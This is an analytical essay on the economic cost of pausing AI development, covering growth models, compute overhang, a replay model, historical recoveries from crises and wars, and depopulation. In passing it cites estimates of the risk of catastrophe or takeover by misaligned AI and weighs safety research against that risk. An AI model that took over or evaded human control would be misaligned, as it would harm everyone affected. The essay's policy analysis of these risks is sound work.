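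A young field may not follow this pattern. In two categories of cancer research, productivity rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it fell. A pause while productivity is rising would leave a gap that grows for a while. AI research may be in such a period, since it is younger than most of the fields in the table.

A more basic objection is that Bloom and colleagues inferred ideas from productivity rather than measuring them. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* reports work by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who counted patents. Since 1977 the average company's patents per dollar of research have risen by about 50 percent, although the data vary too much to be sure of any increase. Breakthrough patents, which differ from earlier patents but resemble later ones, have tripled per dollar. The article concludes that markets have become worse at rewarding inventive companies,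 so good ideas spread less.

This does not determine φ, because a patent doesn't correspond to a fixed gain in productivity. If each patent raises productivity by the same percentage, φ is close to 1 and missed inventions leave a permanent percentage gap. If each adds the same absolute amount, φ is close to 0 and the percentage gap fades.

The same ambiguity affects the crop figures. In an example from an OECD book, constant research effort raises yields by the same absolute amount each year, so the growth rate falls from 1.5 percent to 1 percent. Bloom and colleagues would call that evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, and others would not. On either view, a year without research leaves yields exactly one year behind for as long as research effort stays constant.

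Asterisk's explanation suggests that a pause might slow growth less at first. If companies have good inventions that they have not yet brought to market, they could keep adopting them while research stopped.

### Would the researchers still be there?

These calculations assume that research restarts at full strength. The restart would be slower if skilled researchers had moved on, because much of what they know is not in their papers. When explaining why biological weapons are difficult to make, Clancy told 80,000 Hours that people who want to do frontier biology usually have to go to laboratories to learn techniques that are hard to describe in text.

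Growth models can represent such losses by letting knowledge decay, as *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) does. Suppose 1 percent of knowledge disappears each year. Researchers must then produce 2 percent a year for knowledge to grow by 1 percent, so a one-year halt leaves knowledge 2 percent below where it would have been. This gap also closes twice as fast, because the rate at which it closes is (1−φ) times the 2 percent that researchers produce. With 1−φ still at 3.1, the present value of the loss rises only from 20 to 24 percent of a year's output.

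Losing people may do more harm than losing knowledge. If a tenth of researchers leave during a pause and the field takes five years to replace them, it loses another half a year of research, assuming λ is 1. This risk would be serious if a government closed laboratories outright, but it is smaller under the proposals of the AI Futures Project and Amodei, which would keep engineers at work. Researchers who leave AI may also speed up whatever field they move to.

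Lower research funding could also weaken the catch-up. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* includes a version of its model in which countries pay for research out of their output. A pause then lowers output, which lowers research spending, so the delayed economy recovers more slowly than φ alone would suggest. Davidson thinks a related effect was important in the past, when successful research persuaded people to fund more of it, but that it matters less now that the value of research is well known.

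If AI systems do a growing share of research, the research effort available in 2040 depends on how good those systems are by then as well as on the date, and a pause would hold them back. In the extreme case, where research effort depended entirely on AI progress, a one-year pause would delay that effort by a year, as Jones and Summers assume, and the economy would stay a full year behind.

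## Can a late start be made up with more computing power?

A field can make up lost time only if some input to its research keeps growing during the delay. The number of human researchers grows by a few percent a year, so a pause adds few researchers to help the field catch up. AI research also depends on computing power, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run their models. Gan cites an estimate that the computing power used for training has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. A company that stopped improving its models for a year could keep adding chips, and would restart with far more than it had before.

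### Repeating the same path with fewer chips

Gan models the period from the point where AI fully automates software engineering to the point where it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A single leading company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. At full speed the shares are 45, 50 and 5 percent, and the period lasts 18 months. Total computing power doubles every six months whatever the company does. Capability then rises at the speed

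speed = P × √(x × K)

Here *K* is total computing power, *x* is the share that goes to capability research, and *P* is the productivity of that research. *P* rises tenfold over the period because better models help build their successors. The square root means four times as much computing power makes research twice as fast, which is like setting λ to 0.5 in the idea production function.

Now suppose the company starts a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled in the meantime, so one eighth of the new total equals half of the old. If it spends that eighth on capability research, it has as much computing power for research at each stage as the on-time company had. Its models are the same too, so *P* is the same, and it reaches every milestone exactly twelve months late. Gan calls this the *replay identity*.

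The replay frees three eighths of the company's computing power but recovers no time. To catch up, the company has to spend more than an eighth of its computing power on capability research. If it returns to its usual half, it starts at twice the original speed, because the square root of computing power doubles every year. It then finishes in about 11 months instead of 18. The earliest milestones are still almost a year late, but the lag shrinks to 5.2 months by the last one. Putting every chip into capability research would still leave the company 2.6 months late at the end. If the full-speed period were 36 months instead of 18, spending the usual half would reduce the final lag to two months, because the company would have longer to use its extra chips.

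Customers can recover more than one would expect from the dates alone. If the late company keeps safety research at 5 percent and gives customers everything the replay does not need, they get 82.5 percent of its computing power, which is four times the on-time company's total. At each stage of capability, they then have over seven times as much computing power as the on-time company's customers had. Gan assumes that the value of services also rises with the square root of computing power, so each month's services are worth about 2.7 times as much as the on-time company's were at the same stage, though they still arrive a year later.

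### What the delay costs customers

Gan's main policy is a year of only safety research, followed by a replay. It puts the spare seven eighths of computing power into safety instead, so customers get nothing until month 30. The table compares this policy with two versions that have smaller economic losses. The risk figures assume that safety research is as productive as he estimates.

| Policy | Months of safety research only | Share for safety after the restart | Five-year customer value lost | Two-year customer value lost | Risk of catastrophe |
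|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 0 | 5% | none | none | 75% |
| All spare computing power to safety | 12 | 87.5% | 13% | all | 2% |
| Spare computing power to customers | 12 | 5% | 4.7% | about half | 9% |
| Cheapest replay that keeps monthly risk under a set limit | 7.5 | 40% | 4.1% | about half | 8% |

The most expensive policy protects against safety research being less productive than expected. If the research is only 69 percent as productive, that policy still keeps monthly risk under the limit, and the total risk is 8 percent. A regulator confident that the research will be as productive as expected could choose the cheapest version, which costs less than a third as much over five years.

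The losses look small over five years because services grow so fast. At full speed, the first five years are worth 13.65 times as much as the first two. The result also depends on Gan's assumption that capability stays constant once AI outperforms top experts, which lets the late company match the on-time one from month 30. If capability kept rising and the company kept to the replay, it would stay a year behind. With a 36-month course, customers would get nothing until month 48, and the most expensive policy would cost 43 percent of five-year value, while the cheapest replay would cost 6.1 percent.

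These numbers come from a scenario whose main inputs, including the 18-month course and the 75 percent risk at full speed, are judgments by the AI Futures Project. The group also guessed that good regulation could cut the risk to about 40 percent without losing the American lead over China. Gan treats that regulation as a one-year pause and works out how productive safety research would have to be to cut the risk that much. A month of it, at the usual 5 percent share, would have to remove 8.3 percent of all later risk, a figure nobody has measured. Other estimates of the starting risk are much lower. Gan cites one group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 percent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. Using these estimates would change the risk column but not the replay identity, which depends only on computing power.

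### Would companies keep buying chips?

Gan says one limit of his model is its assumption that computing power grows regardless of policy. The company uses half of its chips for capability research, so a pause would remove a large source of demand for chips. The table shows how slower growth in computing power would change the position of a company that pauses for a year at the start of an 18-month course.

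| Computing power doubles every | Share needed to repeat the path a year late | Delay of the last milestone if the company uses its usual half |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 12.5% | 5.2 months |
| 12 months | 25% | 7.6 months |
| 24 months | 35% | 9.4 months |
| No growth | 50% | 12 months |

A short pause would probably not slow the growth of computing power much, because companies order chips and buildings years ahead. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years. Meta's Hyperion data centre, which will draw more than 1.5 gigawatts, will take four to five years. Companies would already have ordered most of what arrived during a one-year pause, though they could cancel some of it.

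Customers could also take over many of the freed chips. *The AI Vibe Shift Has Officially Arrived* (Thompson 2026) describes the industry's change from having too few customers to having too little computing power. In Gan's scenario, moving the capability share to customers would roughly double their computing power. If their use kept doubling every six months, they would fill the extra capacity in under seven months, and companies would need new chips again. Their use might grow more slowly, since they would have no better models to use.

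The effect on demand also depends on which work a pause stops. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, of which only about a tenth went to the final training runs of the models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. A rule that banned only large final runs would leave most of the demand for research chips in place. It would also let companies keep learning how to build the next model, so they could move faster once the rule ended.

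Investors might still lose confidence. Willison (2026) quotes the policy writer Dean Ball, who argued in June 2026 against limiting new models to customers approved by the US government. Ball said that companies recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors match it, and that plans for new data centres assume a worldwide market. His objection applies most directly to limits on who can use a model. A pause that left existing models on sale everywhere would preserve the market, but it would also let competitors catch up and push prices down. Over several years, lower profits would probably mean fewer new chip factories.

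Growth in computing power may slow even without a pause. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses OpenAI's spending forecasts to 2030 to estimate how a slowdown would affect the length of software tasks that AI can complete. With the slowdown, AI that succeeds half the time at month-long tasks would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The estimate assumes that AI does not greatly accelerate its own development through better software alone. If the estimate is right, a company that paused around 2030 would gain fewer extra chips by waiting than one that paused while computing power was still growing quickly.

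### An abrupt restart

If companies do keep buying chips during a long pause, the surplus could make the restart very fast. People who work on AI policy call this surplus a *compute overhang*. The land speed record is a partial precedent. *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* describes how progress in the record stopped in 1939 and did not really resume until 1963. The record then rose extremely quickly for two years, though it did not quite regain its earlier trend. Cars depend heavily on their engines, and more powerful ones had become available in the meantime. The AI boom also drew on existing manufacturing capacity. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* points out that factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, before ChatGPT appeared in 2022.

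The surplus would be much larger under the AI Futures Project's plan for an agreement between the United States and China. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033, while the agreement held software back, and about another hundredfold by 2040. It uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as much computing power makes AI's rapid self-improvement about five times faster. Self-improvement that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

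Gan's square root implies a smaller speedup, with research ten times faster in 2033 and a hundred times faster in 2040. Either way, the extra computing power can save no more time than development would have taken without it. If the agreement held software back from 2030 to 2033, and a year's development then took two weeks, development would still finish about two years late. If the agreement collapsed in 2040 instead, development would finish about nine years late. Factories, power stations and businesses would also need time to respond.

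A faster restart also leaves less time to notice and correct mistakes, and gaining that time is the usual reason for pausing. In Gan's model, however, speed after a pause lowers the risk, because the company spends less time with each dangerous AI system. A one-year pause at the start lowers the risk by almost five percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing. This assumes that the danger from each advance doesn't depend on how quickly the company makes it. If rapid advances are more dangerous, the surplus computing power could raise the risk instead. Forethought thinks the harm would be greatest if a shortage of chips would otherwise have slowed AI development, because the pause would then turn a slow takeoff into a rapid one.

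A surplus of computing power also makes an agreement harder to keep. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a country six months behind the leader that secretly resumes research while the leader stays paused. It would need twelve months to catch up if it resumed at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year of growth in computing power, and 5.7 months after two years. The leader therefore has less and less time to detect cheating and respond. Under Gan's assumptions about costs and national interests, monitoring strict enough to deter cheating is worthwhile only for about the first 19 months. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last almost 32 months, still well short of the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's plan.

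To deter cheating, that plan would have each country put its data centres where the other could destroy them. Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the threat. To stop the cheating country from soon rebuilding, they would also have to destroy its chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy. That would reduce output far more than the pause itself.

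Forethought leans towards the opposite approach of banning new chips and chip factories at first while letting software improve slowly. Developers could allow more chips later, whereas a government that had let the surplus build up would find it hard to get rid of. The drawback is that software improvements may produce models whose reasoning is harder for people to follow than that of larger models built with more chips. The ban also removes the means of making up lost growth. A company that stopped all development for a year under the ban would restart with the same computing power as before, need its full half share to repeat the old path, and finish a year late.

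## What did past interruptions of growth and research cost?

A growth model can predict either that an economy makes up for a lost year or that it stays behind for good, depending on its assumptions. Economists have also studied real interruptions, such as financial crises, wars and the dismissal of scientists, and measured how much growth and research recovered afterwards.

### The Great Depression

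US income per person fell by nearly 20 percent in four years during the Great Depression and was passing its earlier peak by 1939, according to *The Facts of Economic Growth*. Ten years of growth at 2 percent would have raised it by about 22 percent, so in 1939 the economy was still about 18 percent below its trend, or ten years behind. It later closed nearly all of that gap. Fernald and Jones, in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, describe the Depression as a persistent but not permanent departure from the 2 percent trend. A forecast for 1987 that extended the 1880 to 1929 trend would have been off by only about 5 percent of output.

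The recovery from the Great Depression looks complete partly because of the trend line used to measure it. Growth was slightly slower before 1929 than afterwards, and some of the faster growth may not have been catch-up.

Milton Friedman compared the economy to a string glued lightly to the underside of a board, which represents the most the economy can produce. A recession plucks the string down, but it then returns to the board, so on this view the economy loses output only while the recession lasts. In 1982 Charles Nelson and Charles Plosser tested 14 US economic series. For all but unemployment, they could not rule out the opposite view, that each shock permanently moves the economy onto a new path. Their tests were also too weak to rule out Friedman's view.

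*Hysteresis and Business Cycles*, by Cerra, Fatás and Saxena, reviews the long debate that followed. Models that allow for a rebound after recessions suggest that US recessions do little permanent harm. The same models show hardly any rebound in other countries, so the American recovery after 1929 may be a poor guide to recoveries elsewhere.

### Lasting losses after crises

Economists call lasting damage from a temporary shock *scarring*. Cerra and Saxena (2008), in *Growth Dynamics*, looked for it in a large set of rich, emerging, developing and formerly communist countries. Output that fell in financial crises, and in some political crises, mostly stayed down. According to the economist Chris Blattman's description of their graphs on his blog, output is still well below its old path ten years after a currency crisis, and the loss is three times as large if a banking crisis happens at the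 same time.

Other economists have since revised these estimates. In *Is Economic Recovery a Myth?*, Teulings and Zubanov showed that the standard method is very sensitive to mistakes in the assumed model. They used a more robust method and still found little sign of recovery from banking crises. Cerra and Saxena had reported a partial rebound after civil wars, but Mueller (2012), in a comment also titled *Growth Dynamics*, showed that they had coded the wars wrongly. His corrected loss is larger than for any other crisis they studied.

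Another objection is that some countries were producing more than they could sustain before the crisis, so we shouldn't expect their output to return to its old path. Cerra and Saxena did find that people were too optimistic about growth before financial crises.

In *The scarring effects of deep contractions*, Aikman, Drehmann and colleagues (2022) ranked contractions in 24 countries between 1970 and 2019 by severity, then compared growth over the ten years from the start of each with growth over other ten-year periods. A permanent 5 percent loss of output lowers average growth over ten years by half a percentage point a year, while a loss recovered within the decade leaves it unchanged. Only about the worst fifth of contractions left a lasting loss, and it made little difference whether the cause was a financial crisis, an oil shock or high interest rates. The result was the same when they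 measured from two or three years earlier, before any boom that preceded the contraction.

Wars do at least as much damage. Three recent studies estimate the losses in countries where the fighting took place: a chapter for the International Monetary Fund by Balima, Ladreit and colleagues (2026), *Price of War* (2026) and *The Economic Consequences of War*. The table shows how far behind schedule each estimated loss would put an economy growing at 2 percent a year.

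| Shock | Study | Sample | Output loss | Date lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very deep contraction | Aikman and colleagues | 24 countries, 1970–2019 | 4.75% after ten years, in an average advanced economy | 2.4 years |
| War | Balima and colleagues | Conflicts since 1946 | 7% within five years, some of it lasting over a decade | 3.6 years |
| Banking crisis | Teulings and Zubanov | 99 countries, 1974–2001 | About 10%, with little sign of recovery | 5.3 years |
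| War of average intensity | *Price of War* | 60 countries over 150 years | Almost 10% | 5.3 years |
| War | *The Economic Consequences of War* | 115 conflicts, 145 countries, 75 years | 13%, with no recovery after ten years | 7 years |
| Civil war | Mueller | The crises in Cerra and Saxena | 18% | 9.9 years |

Ten years is too short to distinguish a permanent loss from a slow recovery. If a 10 percent gap halved every 22 years, as Bloom and colleagues' figures imply for missed research, a 7.3 percent gap would remain after ten years. Few of these studies could distinguish that from no recovery.

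Much of the lasting damage from recessions also seems to come from lower employment and investment rather than missed discoveries. *Estimating Hysteresis Effects* (Furlanetto, Lepetit and colleagues, 2025) found that when a recession does permanent harm, employment and investment stay lower while output per worker hardly changes. Some people stay unemployed for years and others stop looking for work. *The Global Economic Recovery 10 Years After the 2008 Financial Crisis* (Chen, Mrkaic and Nabar, 2019) found lasting losses even in countries that had no banking crisis in 2007 and 2008, and traced much of them to weak investment.

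These results therefore provide little evidence about the returns to existing knowledge, φ. A pause in training new AI models need not put many people out of work, but it could leave a scar of this kind if falling share prices and cancelled data centres set off a deep recession.

Covid-19 caused the deepest recession since the Second World War, but much of the world recovered quickly. Global output per person in 2025 was 10 percent higher than just before the pandemic, which NL4WorldBank's *Global economic resilience masks an uneven growth outlook* (2026) calls the strongest recovery in six decades. However, if output per person would otherwise have grown by 2 percent a year, it would have risen 12.6 percent over those six years, so the world is still about a year behind that trend.

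The recovery was also uneven. Income per person is above its pre-pandemic level in nearly 90 percent of advanced economies, but still below it in more than a quarter of developing ones. The World Bank (2026) thinks this is partly because governments differed in how much support they gave and for how long.

### Rebuilding what was destroyed

According to standard growth theory, a country that loses buildings and machines but keeps its knowledge should recover fully. The destruction makes capital scarce, so new investment earns unusually high returns until the country has rebuilt.

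Davis and Weinstein (2002), in *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, used the Allied bombing of Japanese cities to test theories of why cities grow where they do. Most of the cities returned to their old place in the size ranking within about 15 years. That is what should happen if cities depend on fixed advantages such as a harbour or a plain. If growth were random, the bombing should have changed the cities' relative sizes permanently. If size itself attracts people and companies, a large enough shock might also do so.

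They measured relative size, so we cannot tell from their result whether Japan as a whole lost output. The reason for the recovery is also less clear than they thought. *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure* uses data on individual city blocks in Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb destroyed the centre. The centre was the main hub of economic activity again within five years, but the location advantages in the data do not explain why. People may have gone back because they expected others to.

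Cities do not always recover the growth they lose in a disaster. After the 1906 San Francisco earthquake, the population of the worst-hit cities grew about 0.75 percentage points a year more slowly than that of unaffected ones. Over the 70 years from 1900, that would leave a city about 40 percent smaller than it would have been. Many settlers were moving to the American West at the time, and they could easily choose somewhere else. A young industry that stops while its competitors continue may likewise fail to recover its lost growth.

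Recovery from wars since 1946 has also been much weaker than growth theory predicts. Balima and colleagues found that output rebounds when peace lasts, but only modestly compared with wartime losses. Employment leads the recovery, while investment and productivity lag, partly because investors remain uncertain and companies struggle to borrow. In about 40 percent of cases, fighting resumed within five years, and output then failed to recover. Equipment is therefore easy to replace only where people have the money and expect to keep what they buy.

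### Losing scientists and losing laboratories

Germany's Nazi government dismissed many scientists, most of them Jewish, and Allied bombs later destroyed many university facilities. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, could compare how these losses affected research because neither event depended on how productive a department was.

When a department lost a tenth of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations and stayed lower in the long run. Losing a tenth of its facilities lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department later recovered. If departments' output is normally distributed, the first loss would move an average department from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, and the second would move it to the 48th. Losing leading scientists was especially harmful because they attract other good scientists.

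Waldinger measured the effect on departments, not on science as a whole. Many of the dismissed scientists went on working abroad, so the world lost less than their old departments did. Under a worldwide halt to AI research, researchers could not continue that work abroad.

Buildings may also be a poor guide to research equipment in general. Universities can replace standard laboratory equipment, but some instruments are unique. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The returns to physical capital*, argue that economists have paid too little attention to this. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition reports in *Innovation and Entrepreneurship Research* that, across 111 events that damaged research institutions, the affected scientists published substantially fewer papers and were cited less. AI chips are easier to replace than unique instruments because competing companies buy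 similar chips.

The First World War and the later boycott of scientists from Germany and its allies cut many researchers off from recent foreign results. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, compared scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from their own country. After 1914 the first group published fewer papers in top journals, produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations, and introduced fewer new scientific terms, including terms that later appeared in patents.

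The quality of the missing work mattered. Productivity fell twice as much among scientists who relied on the top 1 percent of research as among those who relied on the top 3 percent. In absolute terms, it fell most among the most prolific scientists.

This is evidence that existing knowledge helps new research, which implies a higher φ and would slow any catching up. However, the isolated scientists were competing with others who still had the newest results, so some of their loss may have come from repeating work or being second to a discovery. Nobody would be ahead in that way after a pause that everyone observed. A closer parallel is a pause in which AI companies stopped publishing but kept working, because each would lose access to the others' best results.

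### Nuclear power

Nuclear power shows how much might be lost when a single technology slows down. In *Nuclear power learning rates*, Lang (2016) estimates that until about 1970, each doubling of the total capacity built cut costs by 23 percent in the United States and by 27 to 35 percent in the other countries he studied, apart from India. After that, he estimates, each doubling raised costs by 94 percent in the United States, 82 percent in Germany and 23 to 56 percent elsewhere, except in South Korea.

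Lang (2017), in *Nuclear power learning and deployment rates*, then calculated what would have happened if the early trends had continued, using a sample of seven countries with 58 percent of all the power reactors ever built. He concludes that nuclear power could now cost about a tenth of what it does. By replacing coal and gas, it could also have prevented up to 10 million deaths and 164 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions between 1980 and 2015. The estimated yearly loss grew to as many as 540,000 deaths in 2015, compared with an average of about 280,000 a year over the whole period.

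These figures are upper limits. The early learning rates come from a young industry, which had started building only 32 gigawatts of reactors by 1967, when costs began to rise. Lang assumes the same rates could have continued for decades. His figure for 2015 also assumes that countries would have built enough reactors to replace all coal power and three quarters of gas power.

People disagree about how much of the slowdown regulation caused. Lang says something clearly caused the reversal around 1970, but he calls for research to identify the obstacles. Costs followed very different paths in different countries, which could reflect differences in national safety rules, in how countries designed and built their reactors, or both.

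Demand mattered too. In testimony to the US Congress, Merrifield (2020), a former US Nuclear Regulatory Commission member, attributed many recent plant closures to cheap natural gas, subsidised renewable power or both. Regulation might still have made nuclear power too expensive to compete, but a decision to slow the technology cannot account for all of Lang's total.

Whatever the cause, nuclear power's costs were still far above Lang's projection half a century later, so the industry did not simply resume its old path a few years late. Returning to its early learning rates now would not undo the deaths from burning coal in the meantime. If delaying AI postponed medical advances, it could also cause permanent losses of this kind, even if output later caught up completely.

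### How a planned pause would differ

None of these cases was a worldwide, planned pause in one technology. Most of the shocks were local, and the rest of the world went on inventing. A country rebuilding after a war can buy better machines than the ones it lost, and a weakened university department can hire researchers trained elsewhere. After a worldwide pause in AI research, no country would have moved ahead for others to learn from, so recovery could be slower than the local cases suggest. Covid-19 was worldwide, but it interrupted most kinds of work at once, and companies then resumed work they already knew how to do.

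Other differences should make a planned pause less damaging. Crises and bombs arrive with little warning and leave people unemployed or destroy equipment. AI companies would have time to prepare for a pause and could keep their research teams together. Waldinger's results suggest that keeping teams together would matter more than protecting buildings.

Nuclear power is the only case here that concerns a single technology, but its slowdown was not a pause. Countries kept building reactors while costs rose, and no government set a date for returning to the earlier pace. An AI pause with an agreed end date would avoid part of that problem if governments lifted the restrictions on time.

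## Could a delay become permanent because the population falls?

Research can catch up after a pause if research effort keeps growing. Human research effort depends on how many people there are, and the world's population will probably start to shrink this century. If the number of researchers fell for long enough, people might never make some of the discoveries they missed during the pause. A pause meant only to postpone the transition to fast growth might then prevent it.

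### The limit of knowledge

In *The End of Economic Growth?*, Jones (2022) studies models in which growth comes from ideas and the population falls. When φ is below 1, knowledge depends on the running total of past research. If the number of researchers falls by a constant percentage each year, the yearly additions shrink and the total approaches a finite limit. Living standards stop rising while the population slowly vanishes, an outcome Jones calls the "Empty Planet".

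The limit follows from the idea production function. Let research effort fall at the rate η from its present level *S*₀. The yearly addition to A^(1−φ), which is (1−φ) × θ × S^λ, then shrinks at the rate λη. Summed over all future time, the additions come to (1−φ) × θ × S₀^λ / (λη). Dividing by today's A^(1−φ) leaves an expression that contains the present growth rate of knowledge, *g*, so the ratio of final to present knowledge is

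final knowledge / present knowledge = (1 + (1−φ) × g / (λη))^(1/(1−φ))

If 1−φ is 3.1, as Bloom and colleagues' figures imply, λ is 1, and both *g* and η are 1 percent a year, knowledge ends up 1.58 times its present level. An economy growing steadily at 1 percent would gain that much in 46 years, but here that is all the growth that ever happens. With similar values, Jones finds that income per person would end up 60 to 90 percent higher than today. If φ were 1, as in Romer's model, it would end up about 2.7 times as high as today.

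### A ten-year halt

Suppose all research stops for ten years while the number of potential researchers keeps falling by 1 percent a year. Building up the present stock of knowledge would take about 32 years at today's level of effort, and without the halt, future research would add the equivalent of another 100 years. The halt removes 9.5 of these 132 years, or 7.2 percent. Because later ideas are harder to find, final knowledge is only about 2.4 percent lower than it would have been, at 1.54 times its present level.

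This loss is permanent even though φ is far below 1. The delayed economy's knowledge is 8 percent below the on-time path when research restarts and 3.3 percent below it after a century. The gap never shrinks below 2.4 percent, because total research is finite and the missing research remains a fixed share of it.

Meanwhile the date lag grows, because fewer and fewer researchers are left to do the missing work. The late economy reaches the on-time economy's year-50 level 17 years late, its year-100 level 30 years late and its year-200 level 121 years late. It never reaches the levels that the on-time economy reaches after year 235.

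For shorter halts, the loss is roughly proportional to the halt's length, so a one-year halt would lower the limit by about 0.24 percent. Research in other fields would continue during a pause in AI development, making the loss smaller still.

### When late becomes never

A permanent loss of 2.4 percent would be modest if it only lowered output. It could matter far more if advanced AI requires a certain level of knowledge and would free growth from its dependence on human researchers. The table applies the same figures to several possible knowledge thresholds, and its last column gives the longest halt, starting now, after which people could still reach each one.

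| Knowledge required, relative to today | Arrival with no halt | Arrival with a ten-year halt | Longest halt that still allows arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 28 years | 42 years | 141 years |
| 1.4 times | 90 years | 116 years | 52 years |
| 1.5 times | 167 years | 237 years | 21 years |
| 1.55 times | 270 years | never | 7 years |
| 1.6 times | never | never | – |

A ten-year halt would permanently prevent AI only if the knowledge threshold for AI lies between 1.54 and 1.58 times the present level. AI would still arrive if the threshold were lower, and would never have arrived even without the halt if it were higher. For a two-year halt, the threshold would have to lie within half a percent of the upper limit. Nobody knows where the threshold is, but there is no particular reason to expect it to fall in either of these narrow ranges.

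Economy-wide productivity is also a crude measure of whether engineers can build advanced AI. That depends more on computing power and a few fields, such as chip design and machine learning, all of which have progressed much faster than the economy as a whole.

The range would be wider if people also lost knowledge they already had. Jones leaves such losses out of his model but says they would make living standards fall instead of level off. If 1 percent of knowledge disappeared each year, knowledge would peak after 34 years at 12 percent above its present level and then decline. A ten-year halt would lower that peak to 7 percent above the present level. An economy that narrowly missed the threshold would then move further away from it every year.

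Jones cites some historical evidence for such losses, Michael Kremer's example of Tasmania, where the stock of technology shrank over thousands of years. Kremer thought this probably had little importance for the world as a whole. Geruso and Spears (2023), in *With a Whimper*, suggest that better information technology might more than make up for the loss of knowledge in a shrinking population, but they are not sure.

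The size of the economy could matter as well as its knowledge. Geruso and Spears point out that some costs are the same however many people share them. In their example, a 0.1 percent tax on 10 billion people would raise more money to deflect an asteroid than a 50 percent tax on 10 million equally rich people. The cost of training a very large AI model doesn't depend on the population either, so a much smaller world might know how to build one but be unable to afford it.

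### How soon the population will fall

The UN projects that the world's population will grow from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100 (Scoop, *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century*, 2024). The UN Population Division's *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the chance of a peak this century at 80 percent, up from an estimate of around 30 percent a decade earlier.

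The peak could come much sooner. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick (2026), in *Terra Incognita*, think the world's fertility has probably already fallen below the level that keeps a population stable. In their model, the population peaks at 9 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026). They also fitted a model to data from 236 countries since 1950 and found that the country-specific trend was downward in 219 of them and levelling off in none, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026).

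Fertility falls long before population does, because the large generations born when fertility was higher are still having children. This lag makes population forecasts for the next few decades fairly reliable. Geruso and Spears note that the UN's 1968 projection of the population in 2000 was off by only 4.6 percent.

Some countries will shrink much earlier than the world as a whole. AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak* (2024) reports that the UN expects China's population to fall from 1.4 billion in 2024 to 633 million in 2100. That is about 1 percent a year, the same rate as in the example above. To have as many researchers in 2100 as it has now, China would need to more than double the share of its people who do research. India's population, by contrast, will peak at 1.7 billion in the 2060s and then fall by 12 percent by the end of the century, according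 to EcoWatch's account of the same projections.

What happens after 2100 depends on whether fertility stays low. Geruso and Spears calculated how births would decline if every country eventually had the fertility of a present-day region. The next table shows the rates of decline implied by their dates and the results of putting those rates into Jones's formula, assuming research effort falls as fast as births and knowledge grows by 1 percent a year when the decline begins.

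| Children per woman | Where fertility is like this now | Births fall below 10 million a year | Long-run yearly decline | Final knowledge, relative to the start | Lasting loss from a ten-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 2660 | 0.4% | 1.99 times | 1.2% |
| 1.66 | United States | 2445 | 0.7% | 1.73 times | 1.8% |
| 1.5 | Europe | 2345 | 1.0% | 1.58 times | 2.4% |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 2280 | 1.7% | 1.39 times | 3.4% |

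The world has about 140 million births a year now and last had as few as 10 million around 800 BCE. Geruso and Spears are not certain that fertility will stay low. But they found 27 countries with good records where the average number of children women have over their lives has fallen below 1.9 at some point since the generation born in 1950. It has not risen above 2 again in any of them. They also cite a forecast that gives a 90 percent chance of world fertility staying below replacement until 2300.

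Geruso and Spears wrote for readers of *What We Owe the Future*, in which the philosopher William MacAskill discusses long economic stagnation and mentions depopulation as a possible cause. He worries that humanity could get stuck with technology dangerous enough to destroy it, without the further progress that would make it safe. Geruso and Spears think humanity may be racing towards abundance through technology, "but depopulation could win the race".

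### How much time is left

Every delay proposed in 2026 is far shorter than the time depopulation would take. Even the AI Futures Project's date of 2040 for superintelligence is 16 years before the earlier estimate of the population peak and more than 40 years before the UN's. Research effort also need not start falling when the population peaks. If it stayed level until 2085 and then fell by 1 percent a year, a ten-year halt in all research today would lower the limit by 1.7 percent, and a one-year halt by about 0.17 percent.

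Jones does describe a point of no return, but it concerns policies that affect how many children people have. In his model, parents do not take into account that their children may have ideas that benefit everyone, so they have too few. If a government corrects this soon enough, population and living standards both grow forever. If it waits until productivity growth has fallen below about 0.1 percent a year, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet, because extra people then add too little to the knowledge that already exists. In his main example, where the population falls by half a percent a year, an economy whose productivity now grows by 1 percent a year would take about 240 years to reach that point.

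A richer world could also put a larger share of its people into research. If that share rose by 1 percent a year, it would offset a population decline of 1 percent a year. At that rate, a tenfold rise in the share would keep research effort constant for 230 years. Many capable people have never had the chance to do research. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* quotes Jones on the talent the world missed because China and India were poor and because women faced barriers to becoming inventors. Axios' *How economic growth can endure as population growth slows* (2021) suggests that better education and opportunity could keep new ideas coming.

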